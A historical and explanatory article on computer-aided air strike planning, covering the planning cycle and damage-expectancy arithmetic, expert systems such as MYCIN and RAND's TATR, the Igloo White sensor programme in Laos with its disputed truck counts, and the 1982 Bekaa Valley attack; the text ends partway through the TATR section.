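# Automated strike planning by expert systems: what the machine planned and what people did

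## How an air strike is planned and what an expert system does

Automated strike planning uses computer programs for part of the work of preparing an air attack: choosing targets, ranking them, and working out which aircraft and weapons to send. From the late 1970s, military laboratories tried to do this with expert systems, programs that make recommendations by applying rules and facts obtained from human specialists. The programs displayed a list or a plan on a screen. Officers entered the data, changed what they disagreed with and approved the result, and aircrews flew the missions.

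RAND, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, built one of these programs for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. The program, called the tactical air target recommender (TATR), recommended which parts of enemy airfields to attack. In *TATR*, Callero, Waterman and Kipps (1984) also describe how US Air Force officers planned strikes without such a program. Their account is a useful guide to the work because it gives the inputs and product of every step.

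### The planning cycle

Planners prepare missions for a fixed period, usually the next day. They work in four steps to produce an air tasking order, the document that assigns every flying unit its missions for that period.

The cycle starts with a target file. Intelligence analysts reduce raw reports from many sources to records of things that might be worth attacking. Each record lists what the target is, where it is, which organisation it belongs to, what has moved there recently and what it can probably do. For an airfield, the file also covers target elements, which are individual parts of the target such as the fuel storage, the maintenance shelters or the parked aircraft. In 1984 a computer held part of this file, and the rest was in printed text, maps and photographs. The file goes out of date quickly once fighting starts, because the enemy moves and repairs things and one's own attacks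 change what is there.

In the next step, targeting, an officer called a targeteer judges the military value of the elements in the file, picks a subset, and decides what effect to aim for against each. These choices depend on the commander's objectives, the rules of engagement and the vulnerability of each element. The targeteer then produces a ranked list of targets for the following day, with estimates of the weapons required and, for each target, a list of the air defences that must be suppressed.

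Planners do not match particular forces to the list until the third step, force application. They look at which aircraft are available, the weather and the enemy threat, and they seek the best balance between results and the resources lost or used, mainly aircraft and supplies. They usually build packages of bomb-carrying aircraft, fighter escorts, jamming aircraft, reconnaissance aircraft, and others that attack the defences. The plan names the units, the munitions, the ground radar sites that will control the flight, and the times for meeting the tankers and arriving over the target. In the last step, planners put all this into the format of an air tasking order and send it out.

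How long planning takes depends on the urgency. Menner (1997), in *The Navy's Tactical Aircraft Strike Planning Process*, reported that one order typically took 72 hours to prepare, with several in preparation at any moment, but could take 4 to 8 hours in an emergency. On the aircraft carriers he studied, the order arrived some 12 to 18 hours before launch, and the people who would carry it out then began a second round of planning. A strike team with a member from each squadron sketched a rough plan, took it to the air wing commander for questions, and worked out routes, fuel and timing. Briefings started about three hours before the strike. Some orders specified the exact point a bomb should hit, while others gave only an objective and left planners on the ship to find the targets. Crews might also replan in the air if the target or the threat moved.

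### Weaponeering and damage expectancy

One calculation runs through the whole cycle. Weaponeering is estimating which weapons, and how many, would achieve a wanted level of damage. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) gives the basic formula for one aircraft, or other single system, attacking one target:

damage expectancy = probability of damage × probability of arrival

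The probability of damage assumes that the aircraft arrives, so it is multiplied by the probability of arrival to give the damage expectancy. In an invented example, an aircraft has an 80 per cent chance of arriving and a 50 per cent chance of doing the required damage if it does. Its damage expectancy is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If two such aircraft attack independently, the chance that both fail is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the pair's damage expectancy is 0.64. With three aircraft it is 0.78, so a planner who wants at least 0.7 sends three. The guide warns against the common mistake of combining the damage probabilities first and multiplying by the probability of arrival only once. For the pair, that gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, as if either both aircraft arrived or neither did.

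For a target with many parts, planners can also read the probability of damage as the fraction of the target that an attack will put out of action. They can fix the damage and solve for the number of attacking aircraft, or fix the number of aircraft and solve for the damage. The probability alone is not enough to rank targets. In the guide's example, one attack has a 0.70 probability of damage against a parking area with 10 aircraft, and another has a 0.40 probability against an area with 30. The second attack has the lower probability but destroys more aircraft on average, 12 compared with 7.

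These numbers are less certain than they look. The U.S. Air Force describes a weaponeering result as an average over many repetitions, which does not predict what any single bomb will do. Crews under fire behave differently from engineers on a test range, very little usable data comes back from combat, and analysts extrapolate where they lack test data.

### Why planners wanted help

Callero and colleagues gave several reasons for wanting a machine in the second step. Every decision in the cycle involves human judgment under time pressure. The officers who make these decisions come from varied backgrounds and cannot be expected to have much practice at planning a war when one starts. In peacetime the few expert targeteers are scattered across different posts, so their knowledge is never gathered in one place. The data also change at least daily. A program that held the specialists' methods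 could keep an attack plan current and ready for use, train newcomers, and give officers a better plan for the first day of a war than they could improvise.

A weakness in this argument is that, according to the same report, almost nobody had expertise in large-scale war between modern forces, so rules taken from targeteers would have the same gap. The RAND group answered that users must be able to change the program quickly, since planners would have to learn much of the war while fighting it. That is reasonable, but the program's quality would then depend on how well tired people revised its rules in the middle of a campaign.

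### How an expert system works

An expert system consists mainly of a knowledge base, which stores rules and facts, and a separate reasoning procedure, which applies the rules to the facts. Buchanan (1981) explained in *Research on Expert Systems* that builders came to separate the two because people assemble a body of expertise through long correction and refinement, and they need to change one item without rewriting the program around it.

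Here is an invented fact and an invented rule.

- Fact: the cloud ceiling at Northfield airfield is 2,000 feet.
- Rule: if the cloud ceiling at an airfield is below 3,000 feet, then exclude weapons that the pilot aims by eye at that airfield.

The program compares the "if" part of the rule with the stored facts. "An airfield" stands for any airfield, so Northfield fits, and its ceiling of 2,000 feet is below the rule's limit of 3,000. The condition holds, so the rule fires, meaning the program adds a new fact to its store: at Northfield, exclude weapons aimed by eye. That fact may satisfy the "if" part of another rule, forming a chain. If someone corrects the ceiling to 4,000 feet and runs the program again, this rule does not fire, and the program no longer draws the conclusions that depended on it.

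A program can chain rules forward or backward. Working forward, it starts from the data and draws every conclusion the rules allow. Working backward, it starts from a question, finds the rules that could settle it, and looks up or asks for the facts those rules need. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating infections, worked backward. By Buchanan's count, it used about 450 rules and 500 to 1,000 separate facts to cover only a small part of medicine.

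Many systems also use frames, which are records with named slots. A frame for an air mission might have slots for the target, the aircraft type, the unit and the take-off time. Some slots can hold a default value, which stands until someone enters a better one. An empty slot marks something that the person or the program still has to settle. Frames are useful for storing what is normal for a class of things, so that the program can compare a new report with the expected pattern.

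A constraint is a condition that a plan must meet, such as an aircraft being within range of its target. The Northfield rule works as a constraint because it only removes options. Some constraints come from physics. Others are policies set by higher command that a targeteer has no authority to relax.

The hard part of building an expert system is getting the rules, which is usually called *knowledge acquisition*. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter from the Stanford work on MYCIN, defines it as the transfer of problem-solving expertise from some source, usually a human expert, into a program. Textbooks are not enough, because most of what separates an expert from a novice is not in print. The RAND group held long discussions with experienced targeteers, wrote down their rules of thumb more exactly, had them correct the result, and repeated this until they broadly agreed. The group then programmed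 the rules, let targeteers use the program, and revised it again. Coding a rule of thumb often showed that it was vague, incomplete or inconsistent.

This is slow. The artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie estimated that his own system's knowledge base grew by about two rules a week, allowing for time spent finding and fixing errors, and Buchanan thought MYCIN grew at a similar pace. Buchanan also listed a more worrying limit, which was that such programs contained little information about where their own competence ended. Five years later, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) made much the same complaint in *Expert Systems*. If smoke covers Northfield under a high cloud ceiling, the invented rule does not fire, and the screen does not show that the rule's writer never thought of smoke.

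A numerical optimiser, by contrast, searches for the plan that scores highest on a formula someone has written, which might give each target a value and each lost aircraft a penalty. If the search is exact, the result is the best plan by that formula. An expert system does not guarantee this, but nobody has to reduce a commander's priorities to one score, and an officer can read the chain of rules behind a recommendation and dispute a particular rule. Buchanan treated this transparency as a defining feature of expert systems, one that good numerical algorithms and statistical pattern recognition lacked.

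A model trained on data is fitted to examples instead of following rules written by a specialist. Training adjusts large numbers of numerical weights until the model's outputs match the examples, and it is hard to tell from the weights why the model produced a particular output. Planners in 1984 had few records of large modern air wars to use as examples. In practice, a system can mix these categories, as TATR did when it used tables of damage probabilities alongside its rules.

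### Who does which step

Asking whether "the computer planned the strike" is not very useful, since planning is several jobs. Five steps are enough to compare one system with another:

1. entering and correcting the data
2. choosing the targets
3. assigning aircraft and weapons
4. approving the plan
5. carrying it out

These steps do not exactly match RAND's four. Building the target file falls under RAND's first step. Weaponeering begins during targeting in the RAND cycle, but here it is grouped with assigning aircraft and weapons. The tasking order records decisions that planners have already made. Approval and execution are separate steps here because that is where responsibility lies. Under the U.S. Air Force procedures of 1998, targeteers recommended, a commander approved, and units then had some freedom in execution. A wing could change the bomb load or the number of sorties (flights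 by a single aircraft) as long as it informed the operations centre.

A program that does the second and third steps can still influence the fourth. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. This is called automation bias, and it means that approval alone is not proof that anyone examined the plan.

### Four tests of a plan

The easiest test of a plan is whether it breaks any rule. A program can check that every aircraft is within range, every weapon suits the weather, and no aircraft is in two places at once. This check resembles what software engineers call verification, which *Expert System Verification and Validation* sums up as "building the system right". Validation is harder, because it means judging whether the plans are good enough for their purpose. For example, a plan might send six aircraft, all in range and correctly armed, against a fuel store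 that the enemy emptied the day before. The plan would pass the program's check if nobody had written a rule against attacking empty stores, or if nobody had recorded that this one was empty.

Specialists might notice faults in a plan, so one test is to ask whether they agree with it. The best early experience with this test comes from medicine. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter on MYCIN, recounts three studies. In the first, five Stanford infectious-disease specialists reviewed the program's advice on 15 cases and approved just under 75 per cent of it. The team suspected that the reviewers were judging a computer more harshly than they would have judged a colleague. In the second study, half of the ten reviewers came from outside Stanford, and the approval rate was again about 75 per cent. The third study, on meningitis, is reported in full in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*,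 by Yu, Fagan and colleagues. The team mixed the program's advice with that of human prescribers and hid which advice came from the program. Under the same criteria, Stanford's own faculty generally scored below 75 per cent. The experts disagreed with each other, so the program's seemingly disappointing score was about as high as the test allowed.

Most builders of expert systems did less validation than this. *Validation of Expert System Performance* (1986), a report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, called most validation up to then ad hoc and informal.

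A plan that experts approve can still do poorly in simulation. Specialists can share a bad habit, or find each part of a plan sensible but miss that it uses up the aircraft needed on the third day. Simulations are good at keeping track of such things, which is why TATR could project a series of attacks over several days.

But a simulation only works out the consequences of its assumptions. Unless a user entered a damage report, TATR assumed that every planned strike took place and achieved the estimated damage. If the same damage tables are used to produce the plan and to score it, an error in the tables can distort the plan and also make its score too high. The simulation will also leave out enemy deception, a missed tanker rendezvous or a target that moved overnight unless someone has modelled it.

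The last test, comparing the plan with what happened, is the most important and the hardest to carry out. A strike with a damage expectancy of 0.78 against a single bridge will fail about one time in five even if every number behind it is right, so one result is weak evidence about the quality of the plan. Damage is also hard to assess. The U.S. Air Force guide gives the example of a headquarters that has stopped functioning after structural damage to only 40 per cent of one wing, because that wing housed the communications equipment. Analysts can take days or weeks to establish this, while the next tasking order is due tomorrow. The guide also calls for a comparison of how munitions performed with how they were expected to perform, and says that in wartime staffs overlook this part of the assessment most often.

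## Sensor data turned into targets before expert systems: Laos and the Bekaa Valley

Air forces were using computers to help find targets long before RAND built TATR. From late 1967 a US centre in Thailand used them to follow North Vietnamese trucks through Laos. The computers did arithmetic on sensor signals, while people decided what the signals meant and what to bomb. By 1971 the officers and agencies involved disagreed by thousands on how many trucks the strikes had destroyed. In June 1982 the Israeli Air Force attacked Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, after working for nine years to get current information about such targets to its commanders. Much less is known about the Israeli planning, because the details remain classified.

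### From a sensor to an aircraft

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through the forests of southern Laos. Laos was officially neutral, and the United States could not send large numbers of ground troops there to stop the traffic. Instead, it dropped sensors from aircraft in a programme called Igloo White. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, in *Igloo White*, lists three parts: the sensors, aircraft that circled overhead to relay their signals, and the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom in north-eastern Thailand. A unit called Task Force Alpha ran the centre. Correll, in an article also titled *Igloo White*, puts the number of sensors dropped along the trail at 20,000.

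*The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, explains how the sensors worked. Seismic sensors lodged in the ground and registered vibrations. Acoustic sensors, many of them hanging in the trees by their parachutes, transmitted sound. Later models could save battery power by counting impulses and transmitting the count only when the centre requested it. Aircraft planted the sensors in strings along the roads. A passing truck set off the sensors in a string one after another, and the order and timing of the signals showed its direction and speed.

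The relay aircraft retransmitted the signals to Nakhon Phanom, where two leased IBM computers stored them. An analyst pointed a beam of light at part of a screen to see which sensors on a stretch of trail had been active in the past half hour. The display updated every minute. If the pattern looked like a convoy, the analyst used the computer to calculate the vehicles' number, speed and direction.

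The computer could not determine whether the signals came from trucks. Acoustic sensors picked up sounds from every direction, up to a kilometre away. Col. Lee Burcham, who ran targeting for Task Force Alpha in late 1968, recalled that the voices on a sensor tape might belong to North Vietnamese soldiers or be radio interference from a Thai air base or the Saigon police. A later type of sensor responded to the ignition systems of petrol engines, but also to lightning. In a 1971 test, its readings matched those of the sensors around it about 80 per cent of the time. An analyst who doubted a seismic signal could have a colleague switch on a nearby microphone and listen for engines.

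A bombing technique called Commando Bolt, which Task Force Alpha used from the dry season of 1969–70, came closest to an automatic strike. Officers picked busy stretches of road in advance, had aircraft plant up to four strings of sensors along each, and fixed aiming points on the road. An intelligence officer in Thailand watched the display for these stretches. When trucks appeared, he used the computer to predict when they would reach an aiming point. A strike controller, usually an experienced fighter pilot, sat beside him and radioed the place and time to a waiting aircraft. The crew entered these into a small onboard computer, which gave them the course, height and speed needed for the bombs to burst on the aiming point as the trucks arrived.

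The prediction is simple. The sensors in these strings were about 660 feet apart. If a truck sets off one sensor 30 seconds after the one before, it is moving at 22 feet per second, or 15 miles per hour, and will reach an aiming point two miles further on in eight minutes. The calculation does not account for how drivers behave, so if this one pulls off under the trees, the bombs hit an empty road. Air Force crews in F-4 fighter-bombers relied on radio navigation alone to find the aiming point and would probably not have noticed that the truck had gone. Navy and Marine Corps crews in A-6 attack aircraft also had a radar that picked out moving vehicles, which gave them a second check.

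In Commando Bolt, machines gathered most of the data and timed the attack. Officers had chosen the roads and aiming points beforehand, another officer judged which signals were worth a strike, and the crews carried it out. If no trucks came while an aircraft was waiting, the crew bombed one of several fixed targets that Task Force Alpha had picked for the day.

The Vietnam War Commemoration, in *Construction of the Infiltration Surveillance Center Begins*, says that computers sifted the data and analysts then assigned the strikes. This overstates the analysts' authority for most of the period. During the first dry-season campaign, which began in November 1968, controllers at Nakhon Phanom could direct aircraft themselves. Before the campaign ended, the Air Force made them pass their instructions through an airborne command post in a converted C-130 transport. From then on, Task Force Alpha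 mainly supplied intelligence, except in Commando Bolt.

Part of the reason was that mountains blocked radio contact between Thailand and low-flying aircraft. There was also some rivalry. Nalty recounts that Gen. David Jones of the Seventh Air Force, which ran the air war from near Saigon, complained that the sensor staff were "trying to run the show" and gave too little weight to what pilots saw. Task Force Alpha nominated stationary targets, such as storage areas, to Seventh Air Force headquarters. Officers there accepted or refused the nominations and obtained clearance from the US embassy in Laos when the rules required it.

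### Few detections reached a pilot

The sensors produced far more detections than anyone could use. *USAF Operations in Laos* (Clay, 1972), a formerly secret study by the Air Force's Pacific command, estimated that in the dry season of 1969–70, excluding Commando Bolt, Task Force Alpha passed on only 4 per cent of the signal runs it had processed as truck movements. The airborne command post passed about one-eighth of those to an aircraft, so about one detection in 200 reached a pilot. The trucks that crews claimed as a result came to less than 1 per cent of all the trucks they claimed in southern Laos.

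Staff had limited how many movements they reported, because reporting all of them would have overwhelmed the command post. From October 1970 Task Force Alpha could advise crews directly, and by March and April 1971 about 30 per cent of detections were getting through. Crews who received this advice reported destroying 1,885 trucks in those two months. Together with the trucks they reported damaged, these made up 20 per cent of the total for southern Laos. Clay would not give the advisory service full credit, because the crews would have found some of the trucks on their own, and no one could know how many.

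The people using the sensors valued them but relied more on visual reconnaissance. After the first campaign, the Seventh Air Force collected 159 answers to a questionnaire from gunship crews, controllers and staff officers. According to Nalty, 73 per cent called Task Force Alpha's contribution valuable or highly valuable, but 27 per cent named the sensor network as the main influence on their own mission planning, compared with 56 per cent who named visual reconnaissance. The respondents included officers of Task Force Alpha itself, so the approval rate is probably a little too high.

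### The truck count

In the dry season of 1970–71, aircrews claimed more than twice as many trucks as they had the year before. Clay compared the claims with other evidence of how many trucks North Vietnam had lost.

| Measure, dry season of 1970–71 | Trucks |
|---|---|
| Aircrews' claims | 16,226 destroyed and 4,700 damaged |
| The same claims under a stricter definition of "destroyed" | about 11,000 destroyed and 8,000 damaged |
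| Estimated trucks that entered Laos and did not return | about 6,000 |
| Trucks North Vietnam requested from its allies for the following year | 5,000 to 6,000 |

The stricter definition came from a firing test. Most of the claims came from crews of AC-130 gunships, which were transport aircraft fitted with guns. The crews had been counting a truck as destroyed if a 40-millimetre shell hit it directly, and as damaged if a shell landed just short. Near the end of the campaign, the Air Force had gunships fire at ordinary American trucks at Bien Hoa in South Vietnam while observers watched. The near misses did little except flatten tyres, and some direct hits caused only damage that a mechanic could easily repair. The Air Force then told crews to count a truck as destroyed only if it exploded or burned. By that standard, the gunships had destroyed about 4,595 trucks instead of 10,112. The change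 would have removed about a third of the whole force's claims, but the Seventh Air Force never corrected the official total.

This still left nearly twice as many destroyed trucks as seem to have been available. The sensors had detected about 4,500 more trucks entering Laos than leaving it for North Vietnam, and analysts added 1,500 for trucks that the sensors had missed or that were already there. Clay noted that even under the stricter definition, the trucks claimed as destroyed or damaged outnumbered North Vietnam's entire estimated fleet. Yet reconnaissance aircraft kept photographing thousands of trucks in North Vietnam. The crews' reports should also have raised suspicion earlier, because crews claimed twice as many trucks as in the previous dry season but reported fewer of the fires and secondary explosions that go with burning trucks, about 16,000 compared with 22,000.

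The Seventh Air Force had already had this argument in May 1970, when its superiors at Pacific Air Forces pointed out that crews had claimed 6,294 trucks destroyed in a season, although sensor data indicated that at most 2,100 had entered Laos and stayed. The Seventh Air Force replied that the sensors missed much of the traffic because the enemy kept building roads that nobody was monitoring. Later evidence supported this explanation. But if the sensors could not count the trucks entering Laos, they could not count the trucks leaving it either, and the Seventh Air Force was using sensor data to estimate how few supplies got through to South Vietnam and Cambodia.

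For 1970–71 it put this figure at about 12 per cent of what had entered Laos. Analysts started with the number of trucks that the last sensors before the border had detected, subtracted those that crews claimed to have destroyed beyond that point, and added a nominal amount for river traffic. Any exaggeration in the claims therefore made the bombing look more effective in both the truck count and the supply estimate.

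Some of the discrepancy may come from how "destroyed" was defined. North Vietnamese mechanics could salvage an engine or an axle from a burned truck and use it to keep other trucks running. A crew could therefore report accurately under its rules while the fleet shrank by less than the reported total. Clay thought this was the most apparent cause of the gap after the gunships' lax definition.

### Why nobody could settle it

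Between December 1969 and June 1970, a reconnaissance wing was asked to photograph the sites of 4,747 claimed truck kills to check for wrecks. It got good photographs of most of the sites and confirmed 171 of the kills, less than 4 per cent. According to Nalty, a related effort that photographed roads at dawn after the night's attacks confirmed 7 out of 103 in its first six weeks. The Air Force did not lower its totals in response.

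A missing wreck did not prove that a claim was false. Standard maps of southern Laos were wrong by several thousand metres in places, so the photograph might show the wrong piece of road. North Vietnamese crews also dragged wrecks under the trees, sometimes before the reconnaissance aircraft arrived. To produce false claims, they built dummy truck parks and put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks so that a gunship crew would see a fire and report a kill. Even allowing for the bad coordinates and hidden wrecks, the reconnaissance wing's commander thought his crews should have confirmed many more claims.

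Ground checks were possible only on a small scale. The CIA sent roadwatch teams into Laos to observe traffic, and they sometimes found things aircraft had missed. In August 1969 one team walked into a camouflaged park of 52 trucks. The team could not locate it on the air-strike charts, so it went back with reinforcements and explosives, and aircraft used the burning trucks as aiming points. But aircraft could not bomb near a team, and a few patrols could not inspect thousands of reported wrecks in territory the North Vietnamese army controlled.

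South Vietnamese troops entered Laos in strength in February 1971, and counterattacks drove them out after about six weeks. They found more usable roads than expected, including routes that could not be seen in aerial photographs or by pilots flying above 1,500 feet. This supported the Seventh Air Force's claim that the sensors missed traffic, and suggested that the command had underestimated the supplies getting through.

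Fixed targets were easier because planners got feedback on their attacks, which claims about moving trucks did not provide. In October 1970 B-52 bombers began cratering the roads in four areas near the North Vietnamese border. After a week the roads in three of the areas showed little activity, but in the fourth the enemy was still repairing and using them. Investigators found that the bombs there were landing an average of 1,600 feet from the intended point because of an error in the target charts. Planners moved the release point by the same distance and the bombs began to hit. Investigators could find the error because the roads stayed in place and traffic on them was a sign that the attack had failed.

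Officials in Washington used the same poor numbers to argue about what the bombing had achieved. The Seventh Air Force counted each destroyed truck as 2.09 tons of lost supplies and each damaged one as 0.52 tons. For a time it also estimated enemy deaths, partly by assuming that air attacks killed 5 per cent of the soldiers who came down the trail. Nalty calls the casualty estimate an exercise in metaphysics. The Defense Intelligence Agency supported counting trucks and explosions, but the CIA dismissed this as a "numbers game". The CIA thought the only real measure was what North Vietnamese forces did in the South, and argued that the bombing was at most an inconvenience by that measure.

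A study sponsored by the Office of the Secretary of Defense went further in 1970, and found that enough supplies were arriving to support more fighting than the enemy had chosen to do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, objected that this did not explain why North Vietnam kept expanding its road network or why it left its troops short of food and medicine. Their objection has some merit, but a year later they concluded that the enemy could continue the war at its current level almost indefinitely, though it could not sustain large offensives in Cambodia and northern South Vietnam at the same time. Nalty, writing with hindsight, reaches a view close to the CIA's.

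### The Bekaa Valley, 9 June 1982

In the 1973 war with Egypt and Syria, Israeli pilots often flew to the reported position of an Egyptian missile battery and found that it had moved. The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* (2016), named after the 1982 attack and based partly on interviews with participants, reports that after the war Lt. Col. Amos Amir, the air force's head of operations, outlined a new command centre for attacking such batteries. The officer in charge would sit at a computer that received reports of the batteries' locations from every source in real time, instead of working from positions ten hours old. Officers would then use this information to direct the pilots.

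Amir was describing what he intended to build in the mid-1970s, so his words are not evidence of exactly what was running in 1982. The newspaper reports that by then the air force could know at any moment where its targets were, but does not explain how the computer combined the reports or how often it was wrong. *Force Design for Operation "Mole Cricket 19" (1973-1982)* (Finkel, 2019), an article published by the Israeli military, attributes the improvement to changes in command and control, better exercises, and fast experimentation with new equipment. Its only example of immature technology is digital computers in aircraft, not a computer that plans attacks.

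On 9 June 1982 Syria had 19 missile batteries in Lebanon, five of which had arrived during the fighting that week. Maj. Gen. David Ivri, the Israeli air force commander, directed the fighters against Syrian aircraft, and Aviem Sella directed the attack on the batteries. Avi Barber, who led one of the squadrons, gathered his crews that morning. A navigator went over the plan and Barber pointed out targets on a map. The crews had practised this kind of mission for years. About half had trained to use guided bombs, with four allotted to each battery in case some missed. The rest were to attack by older methods if the guided bombs failed.

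Barber released his first bomb about 32 kilometres from a battery. The bomb flew itself at first, and then his navigator steered it to the target. The control centre radioed a code word to confirm the hit.

After 110 minutes the air force had destroyed 15 of the 19 batteries. Sella then stopped the attack because he did not want to risk more crews for the last four, and Ivri agreed. Aircraft destroyed two more batteries the next day and the remaining ones on the last day of the operation. Counts of 15, 17 and 19 can therefore all be correct, depending on when the counting stops. The Jerusalem Post is inconsistent on this, since elsewhere in the same article it credits the air force with eliminating the missile threat in 110 minutes. It reports 90 Syrian aircraft shot down in the first two hours and 97 over three days. The counts of both batteries and aircraft are Israeli.

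The public record supports the view that the Israelis used a computer to combine reports of where the batteries were, but it does not establish that a computer wrote any part of the plan. The best evidence that one might have is indirect. The air force had spent years on its command centre and has kept the details secret. Participants describe people making the decisions that they mention, including when to stop. Given the long rehearsals, officers had probably settled much of the plan well before June 1982. But the five batteries that arrived that week cannot have been in an old plan, at least not at their final positions, so somebody or something had to assign aircraft and bombs to them. A staff officer could have done this by hand, or a program could have proposed an assignment for an officer to approve. The participants' accounts fit either possibility.

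### Which results could be checked

The Israeli result was much easier to verify than the result in Laos, where nobody knew how many trucks there had been and the surviving trucks drove away. The Israeli strikes had 19 targets, and any battery that survived could fire at the next aircraft within range. By the newspaper's account, Syrian forces hit no Israeli aircraft during the three days, which would be hard to explain if many of the batteries had still been working.

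The attack's success does not prove that the computer helped. The Israelis also jammed Syrian communications, used guided bombs they could release from far away, and had trained their crews for years. No published comparison separates the effect of better location data from the effects of these other factors.

Commando Bolt should have been a better test of the computer, because each strike depended on a prediction that trucks would be at a certain place at a certain time. Between October 1970 and April 1971, by Clay's figures, crews made 2,586 strikes on moving trucks and reported 338 trucks destroyed, or about one for every eight strikes. Cloud completely hid the results of nearly 40 per cent of the strikes on trucks over roughly the same period. The F-4s dropped their bombs from 15,000 feet, and Task Force Alpha blamed the height for poor accuracy. The fighter wing saw little or no loss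 of accuracy and asked to fly at 17,000 feet. Even when a crew could see that they had missed, neither side could tell whether the bombs had fallen in the wrong place or the trucks had not been where the computer predicted.

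## TATR: a program that recommended airfield targets

In Laos, computers helped officers find trucks, and the officers chose what to bomb. RAND's tactical air target recommender, TATR, went further and recommended what to bomb, though only at airfields. The program listed the enemy airfields to attack the next day, the target elements to hit on each, and the type and number of aircraft to send. The usual aim was to reduce the number of sorties the enemy could fly. A targeteer then revised the list at a terminal.

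TATR covered only the targeting step of the planning cycle. It did not assign missions to units or set their timing, tasks that a later program, TEMPLAR, attempted. TATR was still a prototype when the project ended. In their 1984 final report, Callero and colleagues wrote that it needed better rules, as well as connections to the Air Force's own databases and weaponeering programs, before it could become operational.

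### The first version

*Toward an Expert Aid for Tactical Air Targeting* (Callero, Gorlin and colleagues, 1981) noted that no standard approach to targeting existed, so RAND had no official procedure to program and had to work one out with targeteers. It set out to test whether an expert system would improve their targeting.

In a note of January 1982, Callero and colleagues described a first version that relied heavily on arithmetic. For each type of aircraft at an airfield, the program multiplied the number of aircraft by a value for that type, a factor for distance, and the share of the airfield's capability that was still working. Adding up the types gave the airfield's threat index. The program then divided the index by the number of attacking aircraft needed to destroy a particular target element. In the printed example, an airfield called Mirow had a threat index of 2,088. Three F-111X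 aircraft could destroy its munitions, which gave a score of 696, the highest on the list. (The F-111X stood in for the real F-111 bomber. RAND made up the performance figures for all its aircraft to avoid using classified data.)

Other targeteers who reviewed this version generally agreed with the approach, but its builders thought the formulas were probably too simple to represent real situations, and that the numbers might imply more knowledge of the enemy than anyone would have. Working targeteers also still relied on qualitative judgement. The 1984 version first rated each target element in words, from "excellent" to "unrecommended", using rules that RAND had refined with targeteers. But it still ranked the airfields by a number, the predicted loss of enemy sorties, so the builders' doubt about the numbers applied to it too.

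### Rules that officers could read

RAND wrote TATR in ROSIE, the Rule-Oriented System for Implementing Expertise, a language it had developed for programs of this kind. *Design of A Rule-Oriented System for Implementing Expertise* (Waterman, Anderson and colleagues, 1979) gave its rules the basic form "IF (conditions) THEN (actions)". RAND's 1981 manual described the language as a stylised version of English and gave readability as the main design goal. *The New ROSIE Reference Manual and User's Guide* (Kipps, Florman and Sowizral, 1987) said its primary purpose was to help with knowledge acquisition. A targeteer who could read a rule could point out where the programmer had misunderstood.

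One TATR rule contains the instruction "let EXCELLENT be the rating for aircraft at that airfield", which an officer can understand without any training in programming. Changing the rule was harder, because the menu option for editing data and rules put the user into ROSIE itself, with a warning that they had to know how to edit files there. RAND argued for TATR partly on the grounds that planners could revise it quickly as they learned about the war. Readable rules would have helped an officer find a fault, but in many cases a ROSIE programmer would probably have had to fix it.

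The program could also explain some of its choices. In the 1982 version, the user could set the amount of commentary on a scale from 1 to 10. At the more detailed settings, the program printed its reasons for rejecting an aircraft, for example that the target was more than 60 nautical miles away and policy kept the A-10X within that distance. Two years after TATR's final report, *An explanation facility for the ROSIE knowledge engineering language* (Florman, Kipps and colleagues, 1986) described a general facility for showing why and how a ROSIE program had reached a conclusion.

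### From a rating to a ranked list

The 1984 version produced its plan in six steps:

1. rate the target elements at each airfield
2. work out which weapons would be effective against them
3. form attack packages
4. estimate how many sorties the enemy would lose
5. display a ranked list
6. revise the list with the user

The prototype held data on four airfields, taken from an unclassified exercise that the Air Force used for training. Each airfield usually needed 80 or more entries, such as the cloud ceiling and the average size of a fuel tank.

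The rating depends on how much the airfield needs an element and how vulnerable the element is. The rules also consider how much of it is still working, how long repairs would take, how active the airfield is and what the attack is meant to achieve. Parked aircraft have a simple rule, based on the share of the airfield's aircraft that are out in the open:

- more than 25 per cent: excellent
- more than 20 per cent: very good
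- more than 15 per cent: good
- otherwise: unrecommended

Airfield 1 has 6 of its 150 aircraft in the open, or 4 per cent, so the program does not recommend attacking them. Airfield 3 has 25 of its 70 in the open, or 36 per cent, which should make them an excellent target. Yet they do not appear on any of the printed lists of recommendations, probably because the database marks them as not vulnerable and the program checks vulnerability before it applies a rating. The report does not explain how a third of the aircraft could be in the open and still not be vulnerable. It also gives no evidence for the three thresholds, which look like round numbers chosen by a specialist.

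For each element it recommends, the program looks for suitable combinations of aircraft, munitions and delivery tactic. Policy rules exclude some of these combinations. For example, an F-16X may not attack an airfield more than 400 miles from its base. The permitted weapons also change in poor weather, defined as a cloud ceiling below 3,500 feet or visibility below 3 miles. Airfield 1 had a ceiling of 4,500 feet and visibility of 5 miles, so the rules allowed F-16Xs against its hardened maintenance shelters. In poor weather they would have required F-111Xs, or F-4Xs with a different load.

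The program then uses tables of arrival and damage probabilities to calculate how many aircraft are needed to reach the desired damage expectancy, which is 0.70 unless the user changes it. Among the packages that reach it, the program chooses the one with the lowest expected losses. Against the runways at airfield 1, for example, five F-4Xs would have a damage expectancy of 0.79 and six F-111Xs would have 0.72. The program chose the F-111Xs because their expected losses were 0.36 aircraft, compared with 0.70 for the F-4Xs. The 1982 version chose the package with the fewest aircraft, so it would have chosen the F-4Xs.

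These loss figures are not realistic. In the report's sample planning session, they come to 6 per cent of the F-16Xs and F-111Xs on the recommended list, whichever airfield the aircraft attack. The packages also include only the aircraft that drop the bombs. RAND left out fighter escorts and the aircraft that suppress air defences, and acknowledged that an operational version would have to include them. A real attack would therefore have needed more aircraft than the list showed. Including them could also have changed the ranking, because a heavily defended airfield needs more supporting aircraft.

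### The scarcest resource

TATR estimates how many sorties an airfield can fly by calculating how many each of the airfield's resources could support and taking the smallest number. In the report's example, the airfield has enough aircraft for 110 sorties, munitions for 120, fuel for 100 and maintenance capacity for 150. Everything else could support at least 140. The airfield can therefore fly 100 sorties before it runs out of fuel.

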